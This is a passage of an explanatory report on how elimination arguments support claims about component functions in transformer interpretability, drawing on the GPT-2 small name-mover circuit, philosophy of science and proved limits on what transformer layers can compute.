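# Process-of-elimination arguments in mechanistic interpretability and the causal tests that check them

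## What does it mean to say that part of a language model has a function?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a neural network, as well as its answers, to explain how the network computes its output. Researchers often want to say what one part of a network does, such as detecting repeated words or recalling facts. They can argue by elimination, which means listing the parts that could do the job, ruling out all but one, and concluding that the remaining part does it. To judge such an argument, readers need to know what the parts are and what "does the job" might mean.

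### From tokens to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This report uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, as its example throughout. Anyone can download the model. It has only 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by present standards, so running thousands of experiments on it takes little computing power. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still used it as a test case in November 2026.

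The model first turns each token into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. This is the start of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps at every token position. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block, and each block adds its output to the stream. If e is the starting vector, a the output of an attention block and m the output of an MLP block, then the stream at any position ends up as

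e + a₀ + m₀ + a₁ + m₁ + … + a₁₁ + m₁₁

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Layers pass information to one another through the stream, which does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask what each term contributed.

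Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, twelve in each layer, and their outputs add up. A head chooses which positions to read and copies information from them, and Elhage and colleagues showed that these two jobs are separable. To choose positions, the head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position i, and a key vector from the stream at each position j up to and including i. The weight it gives to position j is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / 8), where 8 is the square root of the vectors' length, 64. The weights add up to one, and researchers call them the head's attention. To copy information, the head uses a separate pair of matrices to turn the stream at each position into an output vector, then adds the weighted average of these vectors to the stream at position i. A head can therefore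 do either job well and the other badly, for example by attending to the right word but copying nothing useful from it.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. The layer multiplies the position's 768 numbers by a matrix to get 3,072 new ones, passes each of those through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to 768. The 3,072 values in the middle are the layer's neurons. Many neurons don't stand for just one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. Researchers therefore often study directions instead, which are particular weighted combinations of a vector's numbers.

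Layer normalisation stops the components' contributions from simply adding up. Before a block reads the stream, the model subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by a measure of their spread and applies a learned linear map. The divisor depends on the whole stream. For a single fixed input, most analyses treat it as a constant, so that the contributions add up again. But if a researcher changes one component, the divisor also shifts a little, which changes the effective size of every other contribution.

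After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and takes its dot product with a separate vector for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The resulting scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Much of the work on GPT-2 uses the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. A logit difference of x means that the model gives the right answer eˣ times the probability of the wrong one. If the normalisation is held fixed, the logit difference can be split into contributions from each component. A head's direct contribution is the dot product of its output with (u_Mary − u_John), divided by the normalising constant, where u_Mary and u_John are the vocabulary vectors for the two names. A component that makes every name more likely by raising their logits equally contributes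 nothing to the difference, however much the model depends on it.

From here on, a component is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a direction. A component's role is the operation it performs. A circuit is a subset of components, with the connections between them, that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. Newer models change some of the parts but keep the additive stream. In Llama 3, groups of heads share their keys, and DeepSeek-V3 splits its MLP layers into many "experts", only a few of which run on each token.

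### Indirect object identification

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification and, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to explain how GPT-2 small does it. They generated sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 names. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, although the right name's average probability was only 49%. Other runs have found lower accuracy. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for the same model.

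A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 attention heads, in seven groups, carry out something close to this procedure. They number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

| Group | Heads | Where active | What Wang and colleagues say it does |
|---|---|---|---|
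| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after the first "John" | record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal the repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | signal the same repeat, using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the final word | pick up that signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
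| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the final word | attend to the remaining name and copy it into the prediction |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | the final word | attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the final word | contribute little until a researcher removes the name movers |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. Wang and colleagues found that these four heads pass on both which name occurred twice and where it first occurred. They measured the effect of each by replacing the heads' outputs with those they would have produced on altered sentences. Reversing the name information cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position information lowered it to −0.99, so John now had the higher logit. Reversing both lowered it to −3.16.

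These details come from one small model and one kind of sentence, but some of them carry over to other models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the circuit in a larger GPT-2, and *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) includes experiments with the same task on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

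### Four things one might mean

Someone who says that head 9.9 "handles the name" in these sentences could mean any of the following, each a bigger claim than the one before:

- Head 9.9's output contains information about the name Mary.
- Changing head 9.9's output changes the model's answer.
- Head 9.9 attends to a name and copies it into the prediction.
- Nothing else in GPT-2 small does that.

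It is easy to show that a component contains information. Researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier, to guess some fact from the component's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that fact, but the model may not use it. Information also spreads widely through a transformer. Mary's name enters the residual stream with the embedding and can persist at that position through all twelve layers, so any head that gives the position some attention is likely to carry a trace of it. For this reason the philosopher Harding, whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, would say that a system represents something only if it contains the information and uses it for the task.

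It takes an experiment to show that changing a component changes the output. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the final scores with the contribution it makes on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell sharply when they did this for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and rose for heads 10.7 and 11.10. These heads therefore affect the output, but the experiment doesn't establish how. Other results from the same work show why this matters. Tampering with the S-inhibition heads can reverse the model's answer, yet on Wang and colleagues' account those heads only steer the attention of the heads that do the copying. Removing the first MLP layer also damages performance, but nobody takes that as proof that the layer chooses names. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the same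 point about refusal, a chatbot's declining of harmful requests. If editing a layer's activations makes a model refuse, this shows that the edit changes refusal under the conditions tested, but it doesn't yet identify "the" refusal mechanism.

To claim that a component performs an operation is to say what it does with its input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends describing both what activates a component and what follows once it is active. The name-mover explanation covers both, and Wang and colleagues tested each part separately. The heads' attention to the right name averaged 0.59. To test copying, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, passed it through the head's output matrices as if the head had attended only to that position, and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. It was more than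 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This seems to be good evidence of copying, and it differs in kind from a drop in the logit difference because it comes from what the head does to a name.

Even so, a role that fits one task may be only part of what a component does. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits head 9.6 into separate directions and finds distinct functions among them, including one that tracks which entity is salient and one tied to the start of a sequence. The negative name movers are a clearer example. Wang and colleagues described how these heads affect Mary's score and speculated that they keep the model from being too confident. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text and found that it does something more general. When earlier layers predict a word that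 has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's score. After "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of "love", which helps "war". To test this description, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. Few claims about a component's role include a measure of how much of its behaviour they cover. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives a reason to include one, since researchers identify a mechanism by the behaviour they set out to explain, and heads and neurons often don't have a single role.

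The remaining claim is that nothing else does the same thing. It is false for head 9.9 by Wang and colleagues' own account, since 9.6 and 10.0 are name movers too. It is also false for the three heads together, because the backup heads take over when those three are removed. The claim must also specify which components and networks it covers. Wang and colleagues intervened on attention heads and left the MLP layers out of the circuit, so their search could at most have shown that no other head does the same thing. A result for one network also wouldn't establish the same result for other training runs of the same model. He and colleagues compared ten training runs of a single language model and found that about equally accurate networks did the same task with one head, with two, or with at least three.

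Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, complain that Wang and colleagues never stated whether their circuit includes every causal pathway behind the behaviour. This is a little harsh, since Wang and colleagues did test for missing parts and reported that the circuit failed the most demanding version of the test. But the habit Lin and Liu object to is common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as going beyond the evidence, often because of a verb such as "encodes" or the definite article in "the circuit".

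Researchers use arguments by elimination to support the two largest claims, that a component performs an operation and that no other component does. "Head 9.9 must be copying the name, because no other head could" makes both claims. Wang and colleagues measured attention weights and copying scores in the name movers themselves. An argument by elimination instead relies on evidence about all the other components. That evidence is usually of the weaker kinds, either that a probe found no trace of the name in them or that removing them left the answer unchanged.

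## What is an argument by elimination, and when is it valid?

"Head 9.9 must be copying the name, because no other head could" sounds like one step of reasoning, but it depends on four assumptions. Let F be a function, such as copying Mary's name to the end of the sentence, and let C be the component that a researcher credits with it. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The model can't produce the behaviour unless something in it performs F.
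2. The list of candidates includes every component that might perform F.
3. No candidate except C performs F.
4. A single component performs F, rather than several sharing the work.

Therefore C performs F.

The argument is valid, meaning that if all four premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The model produces the behaviour, so something in it performs F. That something is a single component, it is on the list, and it isn't any of the others, so it must be C. The same reasoning holds for any choice of F and C. The conclusion can still be false if a premise is false, and a researcher can be wrong about any of the four.

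### How the premises fail

Researchers have to decide that the behaviour involves F before they can look for the component responsible. Philosophers of science call this step functional decomposition, and the next step, matching each function to a part, localisation. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (short for explainable AI), notes that decomposition assumes that the system's behaviour results from the smaller functions. This assumption can be wrong. For example, if researchers judge GPT-2 small only by the logit difference between Mary and John, a model could score well by lowering John's logit without ever copying Mary's name. Nothing in that model would perform F, but elimination would still lead researchers to attribute F to the last remaining candidate.

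If the list is incomplete, a researcher can be right about every rival on it and still reach a false conclusion, because the real performer is an unlisted rival. This can happen in a transformer even though its code specifies all its parts. A list of all 144 heads and every layer in GPT-2 small still leaves out the neurons inside the layers, the infinitely many directions in the residual stream, and every group of parts that works only as a group. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel from neuroscience. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still read information about a task from the joint activity of many neurons after excluding the neurons that respond selectively to it, so a list of single neurons would be incomplete.

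Sharing causes a different problem, which Hu and colleagues illustrate with an experiment on mice. Neurons on both sides of a mouse's motor cortex keep a planned movement ready during a delay. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the delay. Either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Someone who silenced only one side at a time might have ruled out each in turn and looked for the plan elsewhere. Premise 4 is also false for the three name movers in GPT-2 small.

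The argument would be valid without premise 4 if premise 3 were that no candidate except C plays any part in F, alone or with others. But testing heads one at a time wouldn't establish this stronger premise, because it can miss heads that matter only in combination. There are many combinations to test, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and nearly half a million trios.

The remaining risk is that the researcher mistakenly ruled out a rival on the list that does perform F. The size of this risk depends on how the researcher ruled out the rivals.

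### "It can't" and "it doesn't"

A researcher can rule out a rival by showing that it can't perform F, or by finding experimentally that it doesn't. An MLP layer can't carry Mary's name from one position to another, because it works on each position separately. This holds for every sentence and takes no experiment to establish. Most attention heads could copy a name, so a researcher has to remove a head and see whether the answer changes before excluding it. The result covers only the sentences tested, the kind of removal used, and effects large enough to notice.

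Both methods appear in a case that philosophers of science often discuss. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the Vienna General Hospital, wanted to know why childbed fever killed so many more women in one maternity ward than in the other. From 1841 to 1846 the death rates were 9.92% and 3.88%. *Eliminative Abduction* (Bird, 2010) goes through the explanations Semmelweis considered. Overcrowding couldn't account for the difference, because the safer ward was the more crowded one. Another suggested explanation was that a priest frightened the women when he walked through the ward on his way to the dying. Semmelweis persuaded the priest to take another route, but deaths did not fall.

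Bird takes this to refute the priest hypothesis. The philosopher Alex Broadbent replied that it might not, because the priest's effect might take time to wear off or his sudden absence might have alarmed the patients. Broadbent admitted that such explanations are far-fetched. Similar effects are common in transformers, though. Later components, like the backup name movers, can partly make up for the loss of a head, so a head that performs F may seem to do nothing when it is removed. Hu and colleagues note that the amount of compensation varies from input to input.

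Showing that a component can't perform F avoids this problem, but it depends heavily on how F is defined. An MLP layer can't move Mary's name to the last position, but it could raise the name's score once a head has moved it there. If a researcher rules out the MLP layers using "moves the name" as F, then switches to "makes the model answer Mary" in the conclusion, the MLP layers are candidates again.

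### An invented example with numbers

Suppose a researcher thinks that one component performs F, and assigns a probability of 0.5 to C, 0.3 to rival A, 0.1 to rival B, and 0.1 to some unlisted rival. All numbers in this example are invented. The researcher tests A and B by removing each in turn. The test never shows an effect for a component that doesn't perform F, and it misses 20% of those that do. It shows no effect for either A or B.

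If C or the unlisted rival performs F, this pair of results was certain. If A or B does, it had only a 20% chance. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance gives 0.5 for C, 0.06 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.1 for the unlisted rival. These add up to 0.68, and dividing each by the total gives the new probabilities:

| Who performs F? | Before the tests | After both tests | If the test never missed |
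|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Rival A | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Rival B | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| An unlisted rival | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The researcher has "ruled out" every rival on the list, and there is still about one chance in four that C is the wrong answer. A better test wouldn't help much. Tests on A and B take probability away from A and B and divide it between C and the unlisted rival in proportion to what each had already. C began five times as likely as the unlisted rival and stays five times as likely, however good the test is. In general, if c is the prior for C, u the prior for the unlisted rival, r the combined prior of the listed rivals and m the test's miss rate, then C ends up at

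c / (c + u + m·r)

which can't exceed c / (c + u).

Elimination supports C much more weakly when C starts with no higher a prior than the other candidates. Suppose the researcher considers GPT-2 small's 144 heads equally likely, giving each a prior of 0.00625 and the remaining 0.1 to something that isn't a head. Ruling out 143 heads with the same test raises the probability of the last one to only about 0.02. Even a perfect test would raise it to only 0.06, and the researcher should conclude that the answer is probably not a head.

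The example also assumes two of the premises, because its probabilities add up to one only if exactly one component performs F. If the researcher assigns a probability of 0.1 to the possibility that the behaviour doesn't need F, and reduces the other priors so that the total is still one, C's final probability is 0.63 instead of 0.74.

Testing C itself is much more informative. If a test for F detects it in 80% of the components that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't, then under the original priors, one positive result on C raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.94. That is higher than perfect tests on both A and B could raise it. It is hard to find a test that responds specifically to F rather than to any change in the output. For copying, Wang and colleagues' test of the name movers comes fairly close.

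Repeating the removal of A may add little evidence. If random noise caused the 20% of misses, a second test would catch most of them. But if another component compensated for A the first time, it will probably do so again.

### How likely is it that something is missing from the list?

No experiment on A or B can show whether 0.1 was the right probability for the researcher to give the unlisted rival. Philosophers call this rival the catch-all hypothesis, and they have long argued about how much probability it should get.

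In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill described a precursor of the argument, the method of residues. If causes A, B and C together produce effects a, b and c, and earlier experiments have shown that A produces a and B produces b, then C must produce c. A researcher reasons the same way when they split a logit difference into contributions from each component and attribute the unexplained part to the one component left over. Mill considered the method as rigorous as a controlled experiment if equally good experiments had established the effects of A and B, and if C was the only remaining cause. But he wrote of the second condition that "we can never be quite certain of this", so the evidence was incomplete until someone tested C separately or derived its effect from known laws. The subtraction also assumes that A and B have the same effects in combination as they do alone, which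 isn't true of components that compensate for one another.

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, thinks that scientists have usually been wrong to believe they had considered every serious possibility. Stanford makes the case from history in the 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* and summarises it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Theories of motion went from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to modern physics, and at each stage the evidence taken to support the current theory also supported later theories that nobody had thought of yet. Stanford argues that this pattern is typical and that today's scientists are probably in the same position. Stanford (2009), in *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*, calls the inability to consider all serious alternatives the most significant challenge to scientific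 realism, roughly the view that our best theories are at least approximately true. Ruhmkorff, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, describes argument by elimination as eliminating all but one of the plausible explanations, so anyone who thinks there are probably plausible explanations nobody has considered has little reason to be confident in the one that remains.

Many philosophers think that the mere possibility of a rival isn't enough reason to give up a good theory. Philip Kitcher, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answered "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious". Bird replies more precisely that to know a list is complete, one has to exclude only what could easily have been true, not everything conceivable. Just before the 2008 US election, it was correct to say that McCain or Obama could win and that Ralph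 Nader could not, although a Nader victory was logically possible. When a list is complete in this sense and the evidence refutes all but one entry, Bird thinks the reasoning can give knowledge. He calls this "inference to the only explanation" (in his 2007 paper of that name) to distinguish it from choosing the best of several explanations that remain possible.

Bird's standard seems reasonable, but it is hard to meet in a neural network. Wang and colleagues found eight backup heads for one simple task in a very small model, so an unlisted head or group of heads that copies a name is a serious candidate.

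Could a long and unsuccessful search for rivals count as evidence that there are none? Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that it can, under fairly weak assumptions. Let N be the fact that scientists have looked hard for a rival to a hypothesis and found none. They assume that N becomes no more likely as the number of possible rivals grows, and that the hypothesis becomes no more likely to be adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. They also assume that N bears on the hypothesis only through the number of rivals, and that the difficulty of the problem is independent of that number. Write yᵢ for the probability that there are i rivals, dⱼ for the probability that the problem has difficulty j, tᵢ for the probability that the hypothesis is adequate if there are i rivals, and fᵢⱼ for the probability of N given i rivals and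 difficulty j. If T is the claim that the hypothesis is adequate, then

P(T and N) − P(T)·P(N) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

where the sum runs over every difficulty j and every pair of numbers i and k. Having fewer rivals never lowers t or f, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and no term is negative. As long as both t and f differ for at least one pair that has some probability, the sum is positive and N raises the probability of T. The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many rivals, provided that they aren't certain of it.

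The theorem doesn't give the size of this increase. Dawid and colleagues point out that scientists might also have found no rival because the problem is too hard for them, and that N can support this explanation more strongly than it supports T. In another invented case, there are equally likely to be no rivals or five, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are no rivals, the search is bound to fail. If there are five, it fails 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% when it is hard. The hypothesis is adequate with probability 0.9 if it has no rivals and 0.2 if it has five. When the search fails, the probability that the hypothesis is adequate rises from 0.55 to 0.67, and the probability that the problem is hard rises from 0.50 to 0.63, a slightly larger proportional increase.

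Tushar Menon criticised the argument in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (2019). According to Dawid's reply, *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Menon objects that the argument gives significant support only to someone who has tuned their prior beliefs about the number of rivals in an implausible way. Dawid answers that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. Dawid and colleagues had suggested that such priors might come from the field's record, because if similar theories have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few rivals to choose from. Particle physicists can appeal to such a record, but researchers who study neural networks have a much shorter one. It isn't obvious that their failure to think of another mechanism is better explained by a lack of alternatives than by the difficulty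 of understanding networks.

### What elimination is good for

Even so, elimination is a sensible way to begin because it takes little work. Removing each head of GPT-2 small in turn takes 144 runs of the model per sentence, whereas McDougall and colleagues needed a whole paper to describe what head 10.7 does. Elimination can also turn up things nobody would otherwise have looked for. Despite his reservations, Mill thought the method of residues produced more unexpected results than his other methods, because the cause left over is often too obscure to attract attention.

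Astronomy provides a famous success and a failure of argument by elimination. In the 1840s the known planets couldn't account for the orbit of Uranus. Adams and Leverrier worked out where an eighth planet would have to be, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction, and the same strategy led astronomers to propose a planet called Vulcan between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan didn't exist, and the correct explanation was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which wasn't among the candidates they had considered. The reasoning looked equally good in both cases, and only observation showed which conclusion was true.

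Researchers used both elimination and direct testing to find the cause of AIDS. In Bird's account, they first considered recreational drugs, repeated sexually transmitted infections, an unknown bacterium and an unknown virus. In 1982 doctors found the syndrome in haemophiliacs and people who had received blood transfusions, including a baby, which excluded explanations based on how patients lived. The haemophiliacs had caught it from a filtered clotting agent, and the filters remove bacteria, fungi and parasites. A virus was now the likely cause, but not the only possible one, since some smaller infectious agents also pass through filters and scientists had only begun to study prions (infectious proteins). Looking for a virus directly was difficult, but the high probability of finding one made it worthwhile, and Luc Montagnier isolated one in 1983. According to Bird, that discovery, not elimination,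 established that a virus causes AIDS.

Semmelweis also finished with a direct test. He made medical students wash their hands in chlorinated water before examining patients, and the death rate in their ward fell almost to that of the other ward, averaging 3.57% against 3.05% from 1847 to 1858. But he then claimed that the students had been carrying "cadaveric matter" from the autopsy room. Bird points out that the evidence supported only a vaguer conclusion, that something on the students' hands caused the difference and washing removed it. The specific claim was false. Physicists were more careful about the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get their mass. According to Dawid and colleagues, physicists had found no alternative to the general idea and strongly expected the Large Hadron Collider to confirm it, but did not particularly trust any one version.

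The same caution applies to components. Ruling out every head but one as the source of an effect on Mary's score doesn't show that the remaining head copies her name, because it might work the way the S-inhibition heads do.

In a small enough network, elimination can prove which component performed a function. If a transformer has one layer and a single attention head, and its prediction at the last position depends on an earlier word, that head must have carried the information, because nothing else in the model moves information between positions. The argument is valid because the function is necessary, the list of components is complete, no other component could perform the function, and there is no second head to share it. The same argument can't single out one head in GPT-2 small, where information about Mary can reach the last position through any of the 144 heads, or through several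 in succession.

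## Can the architecture alone show that a component could not do it?

Some exclusions follow from the network's architecture alone. For example, MLP layers cannot move a name between positions. These exclusions hold however the network is trained, and no backup component can weaken them. But theorists have proved only a few such limits, and several others that seem just as certain are false.

### What one layer can't do

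Induction is the task of finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. After "A B C A", the answer is B. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a transformer with a single layer can do this on long inputs only if the layer is very large. Suppose the layer has h attention heads, represents each token by m numbers and keeps each number to p bits. If the model gives the right answer for every sequence of n tokens, then

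h·m·p ≥ (n − 1) / 2C

for some constant C, even if the sequences use only three different tokens. The necessary size therefore grows in proportion to the length of the input.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending a message. Alice has a list of k bits, f₁ to f_k, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice can send Bob a single message but doesn't know which bit Bob wants. The message must be at least k bits long, because with a shorter one, two different lists would sometimes produce the same message and Bob would get a bit wrong. Now suppose they have a one-layer transformer that does induction. They write out the sequence

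e₁ f₁ e₂ f₂ … e_k f_k ?

where Bob chooses the e's, putting "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before all the others. The sequence ends in "?", so the model should output whatever followed the earlier "?", which is Bob's bit.

At the last position, each head outputs a weighted average over all the tokens. In a one-layer model, what a token adds to this average depends only on the token itself, its position and the final "?", so Alice can compute the contribution of the f's without knowing the e's. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of the f's and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds the contribution of the e's, runs the rest of the model and reads off the answer. Alice sends C·h·m·p bits, which must be at least k, or (n − 1)/2.

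The argument fails when there is a second layer, because Alice's contribution can then depend on where Bob put the "?". Heads in the first layer can copy each e onto the bit after it, much as the previous-token heads in GPT-2 small record which word came before. A two-layer model can do the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed vector length, and its bits of precision only have to grow with the logarithm of n.

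This result assumes no unproved conjecture. It also lets the model apply any function to each token before attention and any function to the result afterwards, so adding a powerful MLP doesn't get around the limit. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses the same argument to limit what one layer can do with graphs. But the inequality excludes very little at realistic sizes. One layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers, so at 16 bits per number the product is 147,456. The inequality excludes such a layer only for inputs of several hundred thousand tokens, and GPT-2 small can read only 1,024. It also applies only to models that get every sequence right, not to those that are usually right on ordinary text. And as *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out, bounds of this type don't show that a given number of heads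 will fail whatever the vector length and precision.

### How much two layers can do

A harder version of induction matches the last k tokens instead of only the last one. Earlier constructions needed either k heads in a layer or three layers. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proved, under an additional assumption, that a model with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs can't match four or more tokens.

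*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) constructs a model with MLPs and two layers of one head each that can match the last k tokens against earlier text, for any k. Each position needs two summaries, one of the k tokens ending there and one of the k tokens just before it. The second layer's head compares the final position's summary of its last k tokens with each earlier position's summary of the tokens before it. Where they match, the model predicts the token at that earlier position.

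A simpler version of the construction uses a separate first-layer head for each summary. With only one first-layer head, the model computes the summary of the preceding tokens, weighting them by 3, 9, 27 and so on according to their distance. The MLP then produces the other summary by picking out the oldest token, removing it and adding the current one. Someone who assumed that only attention heads could help with matching would have concluded that this network was too small.

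The construction also needs vectors of length 6S + 3 for a vocabulary of S tokens, which would be about 300,000 for GPT-2. On an input of length T, its error is at most proportional to 1/T if the number of bits of precision grows with log T + k. A model with fixed precision therefore can't use it to match patterns of unlimited length.

### Which limits depend on unproved assumptions?

Proving what several layers can't do is much harder. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) gives evidence that Alice and Bob's method won't extend to two layers, because no comparably short message works for every two-layer transformer. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) uses a different method to prove the first unconditional limit for text-generating transformers with several layers. The task is to apply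 a chain of L functions, each to the result of the one before. A small model with L + 1 layers can do it, but for an input of n tokens, a model with L layers can't if the product of its heads, vector length and bits is at most n^(2^(−4L)). For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so even if the product were only 2, the theorem would apply only to inputs of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷. The theorem therefore shows that depth matters in principle, but it doesn't rule out anything in the models built so far.

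Other limits rest on conjectures that certain problems have no fast solution, and some of these conjectures have turned out to be false. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, and OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and its strong version, SETH. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, lists these refutations and thinks they underline the importance of unconditional proofs. Their effect on claims about transformers is uneven:

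| Claim | What it assumes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer can't do induction unless its size grows with the input | Nothing unproved | Proved |
| Small L-layer models can't apply a chain of L functions | Nothing unproved | Proved |
| In small models, repeating induction k times takes at least about log k layers | The 1-vs-2 cycle conjecture | Open |
| Models with a fixed number of layers can't solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time | TC⁰ ≠ PTIME | Open |
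| Computing many attention heads together is hardly faster than computing them separately | SETH | Assumption refuted |

The 1-vs-2 cycle conjecture concerns how many rounds of communication computers with limited memory need to tell one large ring from two smaller ones. *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) still calls it "widely believed", but people could have said the same of SETH a few months ago. The claim that relied on SETH was about how quickly a computer can run a transformer, so losing that claim doesn't change which functions a component can perform. The one-layer limit for the 3SUM problem is unconditional, so the failure of the 3SUM hypothesis doesn't affect it.

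TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve, using gates that include majority votes. Theorists have proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if their bits of precision grow as the logarithm of the input length. But nobody knows whether TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). These results also hold only for the set-up they assume. With a fixed number of bits, transformers are limited to a smaller class, AC⁰. If they can write out enough intermediate steps before answering, they can solve everything in PTIME, at least with the idealised attention the proof assumes. An argument that rules out a computation in one pass through a model may therefore fail when the model writes out its reasoning.

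### Attention heads can compute

Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved that an MLP neuron can be built out of an attention head. The common summary of a transformer, that attention moves information and MLPs compute, is therefore not strictly true, and researchers can't use it to exclude every attention head from a function that needs a nonlinear calculation.

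Their neuron uses a common nonlinear function, SiLU(x) = x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Let x be the number that the neuron gets from the residual stream before it applies this function. The head can attend to only two places, the current token and a special bias token. The current token has an attention score of 0 and a value of x, and the bias token has a score of −x and a value of 0. The softmax turns the scores into weights of

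1/(1 + e^(−x)) = σ(x) and e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x)) = σ(−x)

so the head outputs

σ(x)·x + σ(−x)·0 = x·σ(x) = SiLU(x)

For example, if x is 2, the head gives 88% of its attention to the current token and outputs 1.76. If x is −2, it gives the current token 12% and outputs −0.24. The nonlinearity comes from the softmax, which every attention head has.

Each neuron needs its own head, so replacing the MLPs in GPT-2 small would take 36,864 extra heads. GPT-2's neurons use GeLU rather than SiLU, but a rescaled SiLU matches GeLU to within 0.0203. Standard heads aren't restricted to two tokens, but Huben and Morris prove that a head's weights can imitate this restriction as closely as desired. They expect a network built this way to train badly.

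None of this is evidence that heads in GPT-2 behave like neurons. Trained models have something that resembles a bias token, since many heads give much of their attention to the first token of the text. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found that 55% of heads in an unmodified GPT-2 gave the first token at least 30% of their attention. Experiments are needed to determine whether any of these heads use it for calculation.

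### Models can know position without being told

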